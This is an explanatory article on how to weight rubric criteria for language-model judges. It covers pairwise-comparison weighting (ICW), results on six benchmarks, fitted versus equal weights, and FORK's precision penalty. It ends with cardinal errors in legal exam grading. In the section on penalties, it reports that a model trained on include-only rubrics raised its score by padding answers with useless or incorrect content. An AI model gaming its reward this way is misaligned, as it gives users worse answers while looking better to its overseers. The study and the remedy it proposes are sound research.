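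1. GPT-4.1 sees the request, the full rubric and two criteria. It names the more important criterion or answers "neutral".
2. It compares the same two criteria again in the opposite order. A preference counts only if both comparisons agree, because models often favor an option for its position.
3. A program enters the results in a matrix. If criterion i is more important than criterion j, the entry in row i and column j is a fixed ratio α, and the reverse entry is 1/α. All other entries are 1.
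4. The program computes the weights from the matrix and checks whether the comparisons contradict one another.

For the question about France, suppose α is 3. GPT-4.1 judges correctness more important than the heading and the closing, and has no consistent preference between those two:

| | Correct | Heading | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

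Each entry should equal the ratio between two weights. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to 1. This is the list of weights w for which multiplying by the matrix A only rescales the list, by the largest factor λ possible:

A × w = λ × w

Here the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first row gives 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is three times 0.6, so λ is 3. The right answer now scores 0.6, and the wrong answer with a heading and a closing scores 0.4.

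If the comparisons fit together perfectly, λ equals the number of criteria K. Otherwise it is larger, and the program measures the excess:

consistency index = (λ − K) / (K − 1)

The consistency ratio is this index divided by its average for random matrices of the same size, which is usually taken to be 0.58 for three criteria.

| Judgments | Weights: correct, heading, closing | λ | Consistency ratio |
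|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness matters most, the others are equal | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Correctness, then heading, then closing | 0.58, 0.28, 0.14 | 3.14 | 0.12 |
| Correctness over heading, heading over closing, closing over correctness | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4.33 | 1.15 |

The last row is contradictory, and its weights are equal again. The middle row is a sensible ranking, but its ratio is still above zero. If correctness counts three times as much as the heading, and the heading three times as much as the closing, correctness should count nine times as much as the closing, but the method allows only three times. The paper proves that such a ranking still produces weights in the right order.

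If the ratio exceeds a set limit, GPT-4.1 compares all the pairs again with its earlier judgments and reasons in view. The program keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent. In the experiments it did this at most once.

The fixed ratio limits how much one criterion can outweigh the rest. For correctness to always outweigh two equally minor criteria combined, α must be greater than 2, and with ten such criteria it must be greater than 10. ICW makes it less likely that minor criteria outweigh a critical one, but does not rule it out.

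### Results on six benchmarks

The paper tested ICW on six sets of paired answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each answer met each criterion, and every weighting method used the same verdicts. The table shows how often the answer labeled better in the benchmark received the higher score, with ties counted as half. The tiers come from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

| Benchmark | What the label reflects | Equal weights | Numbers assigned directly | Tiers assigned directly | ICW |
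|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | Human preference | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | Factual and logical correctness | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Precise-IF | Following exact instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| RubricBench | Preference, source not stated | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| RM-Bench, chat | Preference, source not stated | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
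| RewardBench, hard chat | Preference, source not stated | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% |

On average, assigning numbers directly gained 0.2 percentage points over equal weights, tiers gained 1.5 and ICW gained 2.6. This is evidence that weighting criteria by importance improves rankings a little, and that a model chooses weights better with broad tiers or pairwise comparisons than with numbers.

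The evidence from human preferences is thin. The published accuracies for ResearchQA are consistent with a test set of 338 pairs, or of 169 pairs with half credit for ties, so ICW's gain there would be ten pairs or five. With verdicts from four other judges, ICW raised accuracy on ResearchQA by 1.1 to 1.4 points for three of them and lowered it by 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini. The paper gives no margins of error. Its researchers also chose α and the consistency limit separately for each benchmark, which favors ICW because equal weights have no settings to tune.

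As with HealthBench, disagreement among people limits how many labels any method can match. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), at least three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues treat that rate as a practical upper limit for a model, but the labels are majority votes, which should be somewhat easier to match than one expert's choice.

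Some of ICW's gain may come from giving duplicate criteria less weight rather than from recognizing importance. The paper also tested a method that ignores importance and gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to go together. That method gained 1.7 points over equal weights, slightly more than the tiers did. ICW also prompts GPT-4.1 to rank duplicate or vague criteria below specific, unique ones.

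The prompt also ranks criteria tied to the user's explicit instructions above general quality. This should reduce the weight of requirements that a rubric's author invented, and it may explain why ICW gained most on Precise-IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions. The paper does not test either effect separately or include a gate in the comparison.

Comparing each pair of criteria separately improved accuracy more than revising contradictions did. When GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs in a single call for each order, accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points. Leaving out the revision step lowered it by about 0.8 points. With separate comparisons, a rubric with ten criteria needs 90 calls, or 180 if GPT-4.1 revises the comparisons. The number of calls per answer can still be modest if many answers share the same rubric.

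A better judge can improve accuracy much more than better weights can. Under equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 58.9% with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and 80.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. ICW raised those figures by only 1.8 and 2.8 points.

### Why different weights often give the same result

When a score compares two answers, only the criteria on which their verdicts differ affect the result:

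difference in scores = w₁ × (difference on criterion 1) + … + wₖ × (difference on criterion k)

If a rubric for comparing two dishes includes a "no peanuts" criterion and neither dish contains peanuts, the weight of that criterion has no effect on which dish wins. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why an importance rating may not make a good weight. On the PointRubric benchmark, replacing equal weights with the official ones lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. Official weights may also be poor measures of importance, since *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.2 between experts' weights and a model panel's ratings of necessity.

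*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they were combined. The baseline weighted each criterion by an importance score from 1 to 5 that a model had assigned. More elaborate weighting brought no improvement with one judge and at most a small one, 0.27 points, with another.

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, found a similar result when they trained agents to use tools safely. Their rubric's four dimensions are the choice of tools, their inputs, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness. They compared weights that a model generated for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. Across three trained models, the fixed weights raised safety scores by 0.1 to 3.0 points and changed usefulness scores by between −1.0 and +0.8.

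Weights may still matter despite this result. Neither version was designed to weight all four dimensions equally, and the weights applied to whole dimensions rather than single criteria. The outcome was performance on automated tests, not agreement with people. But leaving out a dimension could matter more than changing the weights. Without the dimension for safe responses, the safety score fell by 12.0 points. RUBAS also doesn't rely on weights alone, because it gives a dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks some non-negotiable criteria.

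Psychologists who study prediction have known since the 1970s that equal weights often work about as well as fitted ones. A short calculation shows why. If K criteria vary equally and every pair has the same correlation r, the correlation between a weighted score and an equally weighted one is:

correlation = Σw × √(1 + (K − 1)r) / √(K × [(1 − r)Σw² + r(Σw)²])

Here Σw is the sum of the weights and Σw² is the sum of their squares. For the recipe's weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is 0.91 if the criteria are unrelated and 0.98 if they correlate at 0.5. Two scores this similar will rank most answers in the same order, even though they can differ on the satay chicken. A benchmark with few critical failures is therefore a weak test of how well a set of weights handles them.

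Weights fitted to people's choices can still do better than equal ones. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EcomWriteBench*, had retail workers compare pairs of texts written for online shops. Three judges scored the texts on the abilities relevant to each task, from a list of 37. A program then looked for non-negative weights that gave the preferred text a clearly higher score, by minimizing a penalty for each pair:

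penalty = [max(0, 1 − weighted difference in scores)]²

The penalty is zero once the preferred text leads by at least one point on a rescaled score. The program first fitted weights for all tasks together, then adjusted them for each category and each task. On new requests, scores with the fitted weights agreed with people on 88.96% of pairs, a higher rate than with equal weights. Conventional scoring by a judge agreed on 78.54%, but that comparison changes the scoring method as well as the weights. The results include only pairs on which the annotators were unanimous, so agreement on ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

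The fitted weights differed sensibly between tasks. Format had the largest share of the weight in food-delivery recommendations, which appear in a fixed layout, while style had the largest share in user reviews. A format error may be a critical failure in a delivery recommendation, because the text can't be displayed properly, but a single set of tiers would treat it as a nitpick in both tasks.

It may also be better to calculate the weighted sum outside the judge. *JudgeProfile* (2026) used reference labels to fit weights for 87 attributes of an answer, then selected the six with the largest weights. A weighted sum of those six matched new labels more often than a judge given the same six as written criteria, by 1.75 to 2.80 points across three judges. Letting the judge aggregate worked better in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but that paper used weights chosen by hand rather than fitted to labels.

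### Penalties for unnecessary and false content

Most criteria reward an answer for including something. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 90.2% of the criteria in RubricHub, a widely used training set, are of this kind, and only 8.6% require the answer to leave something out. A model trained on such rubrics can raise its score by adding material, even if much of it is useless or wrong.

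Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. When the reward was the standard weighted score, the trained model's answers became almost four times as long as the original model's. GPT-5.4 compared the two models' answers without a rubric and chose the trained model's 3.1% of the time.

An obvious fix is to increase the weights of the criteria that forbid something. Ryu and colleagues tried this, with little success:

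| Reward | Rubric criteria covered | Necessary and correct content | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Standard weighted score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Higher weights for forbidden content | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% |
| Overall preference of a judge | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

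Higher weights can only penalize faults that the rubric's author thought of. The method in the last row, called FORK, instead checks everything in the answer. It divides the answer into units of about one sentence, and a judge decides whether each is factually correct. FORK also measures whether each unit is necessary. It gives each criterion one point of credit and divides that point equally among the units that address the criterion, so if four units repeat the same claim, each gets a quarter of a point. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, which the judge sets for each answer.

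Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. FORK combines it with recall, the weighted share of criteria met, in a harmonic mean:

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 gets 0.45, while a simple average would give it 0.6, so covering more criteria does less to make up for padding.

FORK's definition of necessity depends on the rubric, however. If the rubric's author forgot to include a warning about peanuts, a sentence that gives the warning earns no credit and lowers precision, so the gap in the rubric becomes a requirement to leave the warning out. The preference figures come from a language model. Under a different judge prompt, FORK still did well, with 84.8%, but so did the reward based on a judge's overall preference, with 80.8%.

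### Cardinal errors in legal exams

Law examiners face the same problem when one fundamental mistake makes an otherwise good answer unacceptable. Nagl's (2026) review, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, describes a case from Poland in which an official committee failed three model-written exam judgments for such "cardinal" errors, giving them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. A language-model judge gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points, although it had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

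Nagl recommends that examiners define cardinal errors before grading, along with the deduction or lower grade for each. Examiners disagree about which errors alone should fail an answer, so a fixed list at least holds every candidate to the same standard. Nobody has tested whether the list would have changed the Polish result. A gate works only if the judge detects the error. If the judge classed the legal reasoning as correct, it would have passed the judgments anyway.

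The proposal also requires the judge to quote the passage that earns each credit, and a program checks whether the quote appears in the answer. If it doesn't, the system reruns the judge or refers the answer to an examiner. It never takes points from the candidate, because the mistake is the judge's.

The check cannot establish whether the judge has understood the passage or whether the passage deserves the points. For example, a candidate may state a rule only to reject it. When content is missing, the judge has no passage to quote and must explain the omission instead. Still, a similar check would suit many gates. A judge could be required to quote the ingredient before failing a recipe for containing peanuts, which would at least prevent rejections based on an ingredient that isn't in the recipe.

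Criteria that do not apply also cause a problem for weighted scores. Suppose question A in a law exam is worth four points and question B six, and a defensible answer to A means that B never arises. If the total stays at ten, a candidate who gives that answer can get at most 40%. If the total drops to four, the candidate can get full marks for much less work. Nagl leaves the choice of total to the examiner and has a program add up the points, because language models sometimes make mistakes in addition.

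Good weights also can't make up for criteria that fail to capture what makes one answer better. Nagl cites results from JudgmentBench, where practicing attorneys assessed legal answers written at three levels of quality. The attorneys' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers directly, but 0.15 when they used rubrics. For GPT-5.4, the correlations were 0.38 with direct comparison and 0.20 with rubrics. The differences between the answers were artificial. The researchers had prompted a model to write better or worse answers, and this changed every aspect of them at once. Real answers may differ more in the specific points they cover, which a rubric is better suited to detect.
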